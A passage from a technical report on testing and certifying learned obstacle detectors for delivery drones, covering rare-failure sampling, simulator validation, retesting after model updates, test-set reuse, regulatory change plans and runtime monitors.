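The correction works because a gust that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in service counts for a thousandth as much, so each gust contributes, on average, what it would in service. A collision at a gust of 3.72 has a weight of about one in 1,000, and one at 4.0 has a weight of about one in 2,900. In 420 runs, about 210 end in a collision, with an average weight of about one in 5,000. Their weights add up to about 0.042, and dividing by 420 gives one in 10,000.

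The number of runs needed depends on how much the weights vary. If runs without a collision count as zero, the average squared weight in this example is about 5.2 times the square of the failure rate. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.2 for a single run, so the relative error after n runs is √(4.2 ÷ n). The error falls to 10% at about 420 runs, compared with a million for plain sampling.

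In practice, the tester doesn't know that failures begin at 3.72 and has to search for them. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a 2023 NASA paper by Lipkis and Agogino, uses adaptive stress testing to learn where failures lie, then samples around them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did something similar for a learned runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They fitted a statistical model that predicts, for any angle and distance of approach, whether the detector will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. They then ran more simulations where the model was most uncertain, along the apparent edge of the failure region, and among likely failures. The method needed far fewer simulations than plain sampling, and the developers were using it to supplement the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.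 But they calculated the final failure probability from the fitted model, so it leaves out any failure region the model missed.

### Errors that the margin of error leaves out

The 10% error covers only chance variation between runs. If real gusts vary 20% more than the model assumes, the drone fails at 3.1 standard deviations instead of 3.72, which happens about once in 1,000 encounters, ten times as often as estimated. That would use up the invented operator's entire collision allowance. A million plain runs with the same gust model would produce the same underestimate.

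The choice of encounters can matter even more. Lee and colleagues reproduce figures for ACAS X in which the same version had near collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in one simulated set and 187 of every 10,000 in another.

Missing a failure region can be just as harmful. Suppose the drone also hits the mast when a gust from the other side takes the value below −3.5. The true failure rate is then about 3.3 in 10,000. Sampling centred on 3.72 would almost certainly give one in 10,000, still with a margin of error of about 10%, because each run has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling below −3.5.

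*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a partial remedy called a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws some runs from the harsh distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2. In the gust example, the tester would need about 940 runs instead of 420 for a 10% error, and would still have only about a 10% chance of hitting the region below −3.5. But a single collision there would raise the estimate about twentyfold, which would at least alert the tester.

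Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper confidence bound for weighted results. With 95% confidence and a half-and-half mixture, the formula adds at least 17 divided by the number of runs to the estimated failure rate. To show that a drone with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 meets a limit of one in 1,000, the tester would need about 19,000 weighted runs, whereas 2,995 plain runs would be enough if none failed. The method therefore doesn't help the invented operator. It is useful when the true failure rate is close to the limit, because plain sampling then produces some failures and needs many runs to distinguish the rate from the limit.

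### What scenario coverage measures

Testers also want to know what share of the possible situations they have tried. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, measured this for a simulated drone surveying a mine. Their grid has five factors with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether there is an obstacle on it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 32 situations, and coverage is the share of these tested. The program picks situations at random, so if each is equally likely, it needs about 130 runs on average to reach all 32.

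To evaluate the method, the team put three faults into the drone's software on purpose and checked whether the tests detected a safety violation:

| Seeded fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The drone detects a person three seconds late | It fails to slow down |
| The software reports a false collision every 20 seconds | The drone hits a wall |
| The software treats a waypoint as reached from too far away | The drone steers wrongly and collides |

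All three faults led to violations that the system logged, which shows that the monitoring works, but a method that detects only 37% of such faults could also catch three out of three. A three-second delay is also large when a few tenths of a second can decide whether the drone hits something. For learned detection, a more relevant seeded fault would be a model trained without pictures of cranes. If the tests don't reveal that gap in the training data, they probably won't reveal an accidental one either.

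The tests also found a problem that nobody had introduced on purpose. In total darkness, the drone flew for a while using its depth camera, then hit a bar.

Full coverage would mean only that each of the 32 situations had come up at least once, and the percentage depends on which factors the team chose. If Proma and colleagues added airflow to the grid, with the values "still" and "strong", there would be 64 situations. For a team that had tested all 32 original situations in still air, coverage would drop from 100% to 50% without any change to the drone or the tests.

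A simulation can leave out a factor because nobody expected it to matter. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) describes 15 real flights through a forest at one metre per second, of which 12 succeeded. In the other three, leaves apparently stirred up by the drone surrounded it, and it hit the ground. Leaves also affected ten of the successful flights and caused 14 sharp dodges. A tester could have simulated every arrangement of trees without finding this problem.

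### Checking the simulator against matched flights

A simulated failure may come from a flaw in the simulator. Searches are good at finding such flaws because they move towards whatever makes the score worse. The simulator may also miss a real failure, such as the blind-spot collision in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*. To check for both problems, the team should fly some scenarios that passed in simulation and some that failed, using a soft or breakaway obstacle for those that failed. It should record the drone's path, the wind, the light and the obstacle's movement, then reproduce each flight in the simulator with the same release.

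The team can then compare the real and simulated detection distances. Suppose that over 20 matched flights, the real detection distance is on average four metres shorter than the simulated one, and the differences have a standard deviation of five metres. If the differences are normally distributed, the real distance on the next flight has a 95% chance of being no more than about 13 metres shorter than the simulated one. A drone that needs 38 metres of warning in calm air should therefore detect obstacles at least 51 metres away in simulation.

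For a 99.9% chance, which is closer to what the hypothetical operator needs, the simulated distance would have to be about 60 metres. That figure is much less certain, because 20 flights are too few to show whether the differences still follow a normal distribution so far from the average. Those flights may also not include the most important exceptions, such as a cable that the real camera can't pick out against a hedge.

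The flights should also cover the conditions in which the operator wants to rely on the simulator, because agreement between the two on a calm, bright day is weak evidence that they will agree in a gust at dusk. If the team adjusts the simulator to fit the flights, it needs new flights to check the adjusted version, just as it needs a held-out test set to check a detector.

### The case for scenario testing

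Defenders of scenario testing can cite ACAS X. Researchers compared it with its predecessor, TCAS, in simulated encounters, including one set of more than 75 million, far more than anyone could fly. The simulated risk of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, depending on the set. The model used in the two-aircraft searches came from extensive radar data covering all US airspace. Searches also gave the developers specific weaknesses to consider while they could still change the design. In September 2018, RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard.

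They can also argue that assumptions are more explicit in simulation than in flight testing. Flight tests leave out conditions too, often without anyone recording which ones. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, accepts that a simulated failure bound depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. It argues that the evidence is still valuable because other people can examine and challenge those assumptions. Proma and colleagues make a similar point about coverage. The number of possible situations is unlimited, so every team has to choose where to start, and a grid at least records that choice.

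Simulation can also build on evidence from other tests. *ScenicProver* (2025) describes a simulated drone that has to fly along a wall in wind, which disturbs both its steering and its estimate of its position. Separate evidence about each component already covered 53% of the expected conditions, so the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 47%. This saving depends on the evidence about the components being sound.

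These arguments are strong for finding failures and for comparing two systems on the same encounters, because some of the simulator's errors affect both systems alike. They are weaker for estimating how often a learned detector would miss obstacles. In Lee and colleagues' searches, ACAS X received exact sensor readings, so the searches didn't have to simulate camera images. Its developers also had radar records of ordinary air traffic. No comparable records exist for kites, cranes and plastic sheets, and an operator that meets 50 unmapped obstacles a year can't collect them quickly. An operator estimating a failure rate in simulation should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible mixes of obstacles and weather, and report the highest result as well as the most likely one.

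## Retesting when the training data and the model change

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 was returning to its landing pad in light rain at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), NTSB documents attribute the crashes to faulty lidar readings, which caused the software to register the drones as landed. A software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

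The lidar was measuring height, so these were not failures of learned obstacle detection. But retraining a detector can also make it worse in a condition that nobody was trying to change. Light rain is common in Oregon in December. The published account doesn't explain what the update was for, or whether Amazon had flown it in rain before.

Amazon had also changed the hardware. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches that pushed in when it touched the ground. A person familiar with the design said the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches, and three people told Bloomberg that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said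 it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

If that description of the MK27 is right, a wrong lidar reading alone could not have shut down its propellers, so a good record in rain for the MK27 would have been weak evidence about the MK30. After any change, the operator should therefore run the changed drone through the tests that the old version passed, starting with common conditions such as rain.

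### Equal scores can hide new failures

Suppose a tester runs an old and a new release of a detector on the same 2,000 encounters. Each misses 40, but they have only 10 misses in common.

| | New release detects | New release misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old release detects | 1,930 | 30 |
| Old release misses | 30 | 10 |

Both releases have a miss rate of 2%, so a report that gave only the totals would show no change. (That is 20 times the invented operator's limit, but the larger numbers make the example easier to follow.) In fact the new release has fixed 30 misses and introduced 30 others. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a newly introduced error a negative flip and measures how common they are:

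negative flip rate = cases that only the new model gets wrong ÷ all cases

Here the rate is 30 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%.

If the test encounters match those in service, the total risk is the same with either release. The operator may still be worse off with the new one, because it has had time to plan around the old misses. For example, it may have stopped evening deliveries on streets with overhead cables after finding that the old release missed cables at dusk. If the new release detects those cables but misses cranes at noon, the operator has no precaution in place for the cranes. The better cable detection also brings no benefit until the operator resumes evening deliveries on those streets.

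Adding data does not prevent these flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes training an existing model further on the old and new data together, which improves the model overall but gives a high negative flip rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when a model gains new categories, because the boundaries between categories move and some objects that the old model classified correctly end up on the wrong side. A developer who adds "kite" to a detector's categories should therefore check paragliders and birds with particular care.

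A new model can also be more fragile than the old one without making more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the old model handled correctly even after small, deliberate alterations, but that the new model gets wrong when they are altered. For a drone, the nearest equivalent is a release that still detects a mast on a clear day but no longer does so through a dirty lens. Repeating only the clear-weather tests would not reveal the loss.

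Some flips come from randomness in training rather than from the new data. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The developer can measure this effect by retraining the old release on its original data and comparing the copy with the original. If the copy has 25 new misses, most of the 30 in the example probably come from chance.

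The old evidence still has some value, because a new release can miss only what the old one missed plus what it newly misses:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + negative flip rate

Suppose the old release passed 5,990 encounters without a miss, which puts its miss rate below 0.05% at 95% confidence. If the new release has no negative flips (misses where the old release succeeded) in another 5,990, its miss rate is below 0.1% with about 90% confidence. A fresh test of the new release would need 2,995 encounters without a miss to show a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Reusing the old evidence therefore saves effort only if comparing two releases takes much less effort than staging an encounter.

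### Comparing releases on the same encounters

Running both releases on the same encounters, called a paired comparison, ensures that neither gets an easier set by luck. The comparison depends only on the encounters that one release detects and the other misses. If the releases are equally good, each of these encounters is equally likely to have been missed by either one. With 60 such encounters, the new release would have to miss at least 37 to be rated worse in a test at the usual 5% level. In the example, that means 47 misses in total for the new release and 33 for the old one.

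The comparison is most precise when the two releases miss mostly the same encounters. If each release were tested on a separate set of 2,000 encounters, the difference between their miss rates would have a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. Testing both on the same encounters lowers it only to 0.39, because the releases share just 10 misses. If they shared 35, it would be about 0.16. Even if the two releases in the example had equal scores, the new one could be about 0.76 percentage points worse than the old one, which is more than seven times the invented operator's permitted miss rate.

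A paired comparison has very little power for rare hazards. At one kite per 200 obstacles, the 2,000 encounters include about ten kites. If the old release detected all ten, the new one would have to miss at least five to be significantly worse at the 5% level. If the miss rate for kites had risen from zero to one in five, the test would reveal the change only about 3% of the time. The tester would need 33 kites for an 80% chance of finding it.

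A result of "no significant difference" on ten kites is therefore almost no evidence that the new model is as good as the old one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) uses a test that treats a new model as unacceptable until the evidence shows that it is worse by no more than a set margin. This is the right default for safety, but ten kites are too few to pass the test. Even if the new release detected all of them, its miss rate on kites could be as high as 26%.

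Detection distances reveal more than counts of missed hazards. Suppose the new release detects all ten kites, but only when they are on average 20 metres closer than when the old release detected them, and the change has a standard deviation of 15 metres across kites. The standard error of the average is about 4.7 metres, so the loss of range is clear even though the new release hasn't missed any kites. With so few kites, the developer should also investigate every new miss individually, whatever the statistical test shows.

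### How a test set wears out

A test set loses value when the developer trains on its failures, but it can also lose value when the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a detector, even if none of its pictures enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 2%, and keeps the one with the fewest misses on a set of 2,000 encounters. If their misses are unrelated, the best version will miss about 28 by luck, for an apparent miss rate of 1.4%. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of tests for language models, warns that even developers acting in good faith adopt techniques that happen to suit a test when they keep improving against it.

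Until 2015, the safe practice was to use a fresh test set for each new question. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed a program called Thresholdout that lets developers reuse a test set. Developers never see the test data and can only ask for scores. If a model's test score is close to its training score, the program returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, the program stops answering altogether.

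Later studies found that reusing test data did less damage than the theory had suggested. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test pictures from ImageNet, a collection for recognising objects. When other researchers built new test sets by the original methods, accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, a similar collection. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to small differences between the old and new pictures. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the models kept almost the same ranking on the new ImageNet pictures, and that public rankings in Kaggle's competitions predicted the rankings on hidden data well.

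There are at least two partial explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that successive models tend to resemble each other. If the 20 versions in the example missed nearly the same encounters, luck would add little to the best version's score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible answers also reduces overfitting, since a developer learns less from each score.

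This gives an operator little reassurance, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a test for obstacles often has only two outcomes, "detected" and "missed", and the operator may have six recordings of kites instead of 50,000 pictures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has studied a case closer to the operator's. Its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes how researchers repeatedly modified and retrained five types of model and scored them on the same fairly small test set. The scores rose well above the models' true performance. Thresholdout reduced the error but made each score less certain. This would be a serious drawback for the invented operator, since noise of even one percentage point is ten times the operator's permitted miss rate.

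A test set can be reliably reused fewer times when developers see detailed results. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that when a test reports several criteria and developers can weight them as they like, the number of test cases needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. This is a problem for obstacle detection because an operator needs separate results for cables, cranes and animals. One workaround is to give the full breakdown to the operator and the regulator, and tell the developer only whether the release passed.

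Another remedy is to seal the test set by having a third party keep the recordings and run each release on them. A refreshed set replaces old recordings with ones made after the developer stopped collecting training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) covers both methods for language models and notes that sealed testing creates bottlenecks. For a drone maker, the delay would probably matter less than the fact that the developer can't examine the failures. Durand and colleagues' compromise of describing failures in general terms helps with this, though every description reveals a little about the set.

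Refreshing the test set makes scores harder to compare across releases, as the ImageNet drop showed. If a new release scores worse on this year's recordings than last year's release did on last year's, the new recordings may be harder. The tester can check by running the old release on the new recordings too. The new recordings also have to show different objects from those in the training data.

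### The chance of a wrong pass over a year

An operator that updates its detector every month makes twelve decisions a year, and each could be wrong. Suppose every release just fails to meet the limit of one miss in 1,000. Each then has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 encounters without a miss. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one release passes wrongly during the year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

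The chance for each release has to be about 0.43% to keep the total for the year at 5%. This requires about 5,450 encounters without a miss instead of 2,995. The table is based on the earlier pace of 20 staged encounters a day.

| Releases a year | Clean encounters for each release | Total for the year | Days of staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 2 | 3,675 | 7,350 | 368 |
| 4 | 4,361 | 17,444 | 872 |
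| 12 | 5,455 | 65,460 | 3,273 |

Fully staged testing of twelve releases, one year's worth, would take nine years. Good releases are also more likely to fail the stricter test. A detector that misses one encounter in 10,000 has a 58% chance of passing a test of 5,455 encounters, compared with 74% for a test of 2,995.

The 46% is a worst case because it assumes every release is borderline. A release that misses two encounters in 1,000, twice the limit, has about a 0.25% chance of passing a test of 2,995 encounters, and twelve such releases have about a 3% chance of producing at least one wrong pass. An operator could reasonably keep the test at 2,995 encounters and tell the regulator that the yearly chance of a wrong pass stays below 5% for releases twice as bad as the limit, but not for borderline ones.

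Replaying recorded encounters makes larger tests practical, but only if the developer learns very little from each result. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) treat the possible results as a tree. If the developer is told only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible versions of the second release, four of the third, and so on, or 4,095 over twelve releases. Dividing the 5% equally among them keeps the chance of any wrong pass during the year at no more than 5%, even though every release is tested on the same set. That set would need about 11,300 encounters, while twelve fresh sets would need more than 65,000 in total.

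The drawback is that even a detector with a miss rate of one in 10,000 would have only about a 32% chance of getting through 11,300 encounters without a miss. Feng and colleagues therefore divide the 5% in a way that makes better use of small test sets. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that modify themselves, spreading one error budget over every possible sequence of decisions. The method doesn't reduce the number of staged flights, because a team has to repeat them with each release to find out how the drone moves.

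Even if chance plays no part, small declines can add up over many releases. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* calls this "bio-creep". If each release is allowed a miss rate up to 10% higher than that of the one before, the rate could reach 3.1 times its original level after twelve releases. Comparing each release with the original prevents this, but a later release could then lose every improvement made since the original and still pass. The operator should therefore compare each release with both the original and the previous release. The operator should also control the chance of error over the whole series, because neither comparison does that by itself.

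### A procedure for each release

The operator can turn all this into a routine, although it will need the maker's help with most of the steps:

1. Freeze the release, including the converted model, the confidence cut-offs, the tracker and the sensor software.
2. Record what changed in the training data, including added and removed recordings, corrected labels, and any pictures taken from earlier tests.
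3. Choose the tests according to the change, and write down the pass mark before running them.
4. Run the old and new releases on a fixed set of rare hazards, then run the new one on the sealed set.
5. Fly the new release in shadow.
6. Install it on a few drones first, and keep the old release ready to restore.

The table suggests which tests each kind of change calls for.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may carry over |
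|---|---|---|
| More training pictures, same network | All detection tests, including weather and false alarms | Tests of the manoeuvre after a detection |
| New obstacle category | The same, with extra cases of similar objects | Tests of the manoeuvre, if the response is the same |
| Lower confidence cut-off | False alarms, and tracking in cluttered scenes | Detections that the higher cut-off already accepted |
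| New sensor or sensor software | Every weather and light condition, starting with the common ones | Tests that do not use that sensor |
| New onboard computer | Accuracy of the converted model, and reaction time | Checks of the training data |
| New area, same release | Hazards and conditions that the old area lacked | Results for obstacles found in both |

The word "may" is important here. At Pendleton, someone could have argued that a lidar update had nothing to do with rain. The operator should skip a test only for a specific technical reason, and should repeat the test if in doubt.

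The fixed set in step 4 contains every past failure, such as a cable above a climbing drone or a crane level with the route. Developers can know what is in it, because it only checks whether old failures have returned. For the same reason, a perfect score on it is not evidence about the miss rate, which has to be measured on the sealed set. The operator's six recordings of kites probably belong in the sealed set until the operator has more. The developer can train on other people's recordings of kites or on edited pictures.

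### Flying the new release in shadow

In shadow running, the old release flies the drone while the new one processes the same sensor data and records what it would have done. If Amazon had tested its updated lidar software this way in the rain, the log would have shown a "landed" signal at 217 feet, but the propellers would have kept turning.

Shadow flights measure false alarms very well. The invented operator's fleet flies about 4,170 hours a month, so a release that gives 0.3 false alarms an hour would produce about 1,250 in a month. Shadow flights are much less useful for measuring misses, because the fleet would have only about four encounters with unmapped obstacles in that time.

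Sightings can supply many more comparisons between the two releases. Drones often pass cranes, trees and birds that they would never have hit, and both releases ought to detect them. Software can flag every disagreement, so a person has to look only at those cases instead of labelling the whole flight. Comparing releases this way would take little enough work to make it worthwhile to carry over old evidence. However, these sightings can't simply count as encounters, because a crane 80 metres to one side is easier to avoid than one straight ahead and looks different to the camera.

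Shadow running also can't reveal a hazard that both releases miss, such as a cable, because the log shows nothing unusual when they agree. A different kind of sensor, or a person checking a random sample of the video, may find some of these misses. Shadow running can't test the new release's manoeuvres either, because the drone follows the old release's path. If the new release would have turned earlier, nobody knows what the drone would have met after the turn.

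The two releases also have to share the onboard computer. If running both slows them down, the log will overstate the new release's reaction times, and the old one may react too slowly to fly the drone safely. If computing power is short, the drone can store its sensor data instead, and the developer can replay it on the ground using the same type of computer the drone carries.

After a successful shadow period, the operator can install the release on, say, five drones. Drones with the same release share its faults, and the Pendleton crashes were only four minutes apart, so one serious unexplained event should be enough to ground every drone with the new release.

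### How regulators handle changes

European rules divide changes to a certified aircraft design into major and minor, and EASA says that it may need new guidance on how to apply this to AI. Its concept paper does deal with four changes to how an applicant uses or builds an approved model:

- the same function in a new place,
- a new function, such as detecting drones with a model built to detect aircraft,
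- new development software,
- a new onboard computer.

For each kind of change, EASA lists which objectives the applicant has to meet again and where it may take credit from earlier work. If a maker moves an unchanged model to a new computer, it can reuse its evidence on data and training, but has to repeat the work of converting the model and testing it on the new hardware. If it gives the model a new function, it has to redo almost everything. In every case, someone has to confirm that the checks are complete.

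None of the four quite fits the most common update to obstacle detection, retraining the same network on more pictures for the same job. The closest is EASA's treatment of transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new but related task. The developer must then meet almost all the objectives again. This is cautious, and probably right given how many new errors retraining can introduce. But a maker that retrained every month and followed this approach each time would spend most of its time collecting evidence.

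EASA also expects makers to keep the training, validation and test sets for each frozen model under version control, along with the tools that processed the data. Without these records, nobody could check whether a crane in the test set had also been in the training data.

The FDA has a faster route for changes to medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the agency when it first applies for approval. The plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued the current version of this non-binding guidance in August 2025, and it recommends the same three parts (FDA, 2025).

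Much of the FDA's testing advice would suit drones. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the last one, set its acceptance criteria in advance, and keep its test data away from the developers. If it plans to reuse the test data, it should explain how it will keep the developers from learning too much about the data. If a change fails testing and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and does not make the change. The FDA also asks about the combined effect of the changes and whether the maker can restore an earlier version.

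A plan for the hypothetical operator's drones might allow the maker to retrain the same network twice a year on new recordings of listed obstacles. A new camera or a route along a river valley would still need separate approval. The regulator could then spend its time checking the quality of the tests instead of reviewing every release.

The regulator approves the test before anyone has seen the release, so a poor test can let through one bad release after another. With only ten kites, for example, a criterion of "no significant increase in missed kites" would nearly always accept a release that missed one in five. The regulator should therefore ask how likely the plan is to pass a release with a given miss rate, both in a single test and over a year of releases. For common obstacles, the maker should be able to give a useful figure. For rare ones, there may be no affordable test that would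 detect a bad release, and the plan should then limit where the drone flies after an update.

### How often to update

Updates are the only way to repair a detector, so slow approval leaves known faults in service or keeps drones on the ground. The FAA approved Amazon's changes to the MK30's height sensing on 12 March 2025, 86 days after the Pendleton crashes. Some of that time went to developing the changes, and Amazon said the crashes were not the main reason it paused flights. A detector that is never updated can also become less suitable as its surroundings change. Frequent updates tend to be smaller, which makes it easier to find the cause of a new failure.

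Frequent updates leave little time to learn how each release performs. A hypothetical operator that has about 50 encounters a year would see only about four per release if it had twelve releases a year.

Suppose an operator's detector misses one crane in five, and cranes make up one in ten of the obstacles its drones encounter. The operator can expect about one crane collision a year, or 0.25 over the next three months. A retrained release that has gone through 299 encounters without a miss probably has a miss rate below 1%, which would mean at most about 0.125 collisions in three months. Installing it early would be better than doing nothing. But if the operator can keep its drones away from building sites for those three months, it can avoid most of the crane risk without installing a release that hasn't been properly tested.

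Makers should therefore treat urgent repairs and routine improvements differently. They can release an urgent repair on limited evidence if they restrict where the drones fly until the full tests are complete. Routine improvements can wait for the next scheduled release and run in shadow mode until then. Using staged encounters alone, the hypothetical operator could test only about one routine release a year, since two would keep the test team busy for 368 days.

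## Flying safely with what the tests cannot cover

Even a well-tested release leaves some doubt, and a small doubt can account for most of the risk. Suppose the invented operator is 90% sure that its drones meet the target of one collision per million hours, but sees a 10% chance that a fault makes them hit every unmapped obstacle, or one per 1,000 hours. The expected collision rate is then:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000

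That is 100 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Strigini (2025) uses the same kind of calculation and argues that strictly monitored operation without surprises can justify reducing such a doubt. Until then, the operator needs to notice when the detector may be unreliable and to limit the harm if it fails.

### The DLR monitor

A runtime monitor separately checks during flight that the system is within the domain it was designed for and that its inputs look familiar. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DLR, the German Aerospace Center, flew in October 2022. It monitors a learned detector that uses a downward-facing camera to search an air taxi's landing site for people. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place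 of people.

One part of the monitor has four sub-monitors, which check that:

- the drone is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, according to satellite positioning and a terrain map
- its speed is no more than 10 metres per second
- the camera points within 10 degrees of straight down
- the drone is inside marked areas of the airfield.

The other part of the monitor measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the grey levels are). The team calculated these four values for every training picture. A new picture counts as unfamiliar if its values fall where the training data had few examples. A safety switch accepts the detector's output only if neither part of the monitor flags a problem.

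The team made 12 flights, some of them deliberately outside the domain, and labelled a random sample of 587 pictures by hand.

| | All sampled pictures | Pictures inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins detected | 51% | 87% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 74% | 96% |

For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other pictures.

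The monitor therefore excluded many of the conditions in which the detector worked badly. The detector still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the domain, where the four sub-monitors gave no warning. Some flights outside the domain were far outside it, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the results show little about a drone at 55 metres.

The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In the team's design, a pilot sees a warning light and a count of recent pictures outside the domain, then decides what to do. A delivery drone that nobody is watching needs an automatic response, such as slowing down or turning back. It also needs to respond before it reaches the limit, because if it turns back only when the wind reaches 10 metres per second, it may have to fly home in stronger wind.

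### Why a familiar picture can hide a cable

The DLR detector used pictures of 1,280 by 960 pixels. A horizontal cable one pixel thick would cover about 0.1% of the picture, and darkening those pixels by a quarter would change the average brightness by less than 0.03%. The other three values would barely change either, so the picture would look familiar whether or not the detector had detected the cable.

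The detector's confidence scores are little help in flagging a missed cable, because a miss may produce no detection, and so no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a lidar detector for cars and found that its confidence scores were worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed object.

A monitor can also examine what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a result if the internal features the model relies on are absent, even if the picture looks valid and the output is confident. This makes sense for landing, where a runway should always be in view. Most pictures from a delivery drone contain no obstacle, so the absence of cable features is normal and doesn't reveal a missed cable.

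*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that testers should judge monitors by how many errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) judges monitors this way for a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic pictures and a picture check modelled on DLR's. The percentages below are derived from its results.

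| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture check | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

On these pictures, the picture check was hardly better than rejecting results at random. It did much better on pictures the researchers had damaged, rejecting every one with medium or heavy defocus blur. But with a medium blur like that of frosted glass, it rejected only about 16% of the wrong results. The check is useful against some lens and camera faults, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to reveal a missed cable.

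A monitor trained on the detector's actual misses works better than a check for unfamiliar inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when a detector would miss a person in a photograph. Three checks for unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor trained on misses scored 0.93, though its average fell to 0.80 on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches and bad-weather scenes. *LFA* (2026) warns that average accuracy scores can hide individual missed objects, so developers should label the monitor's training pictures by whether the detector missed anything.

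False alarms remain the main problem with such monitors. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor also flagged 76% of the good frames. When set to catch half, it flagged 24% of the good frames. A drone could perhaps slow down at each alarm, but it would complete few deliveries if it turned back every time.

A monitor also needs its own tests on rare cases. DLR's tape test covered one severe fault, which changed the edge value at least tenfold. An operator should also test the monitor with raindrops, a smear over one corner of the lens, and a clear picture in which the detector misses a cable. To show that a monitor catches at least 90% of misses, a tester needs 29 independent misses, with the monitor raising an alarm for every one. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would need about 29,000 encounters to produce that many, so testers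 have to create difficult cases.

Results for a monitor apply only to the detector release it was paired with. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that a monitor's effectiveness can't be estimated separately from the system it monitors. A retrained detector may miss different obstacles, including ones the monitor doesn't catch.

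### Other safeguards and the hazards they catch

| Safeguard | Helps with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor of a different kind | Obstacles that one sensor can't detect, such as a mast in the dark | Conditions that impair both sensors |
| Simple braking rule | Large obstacles ahead, including unfamiliar ones | Thin wires, and obstacles above the drone |
| Higher route | Trees, cables and many cranes | Take-off, delivery and landing |
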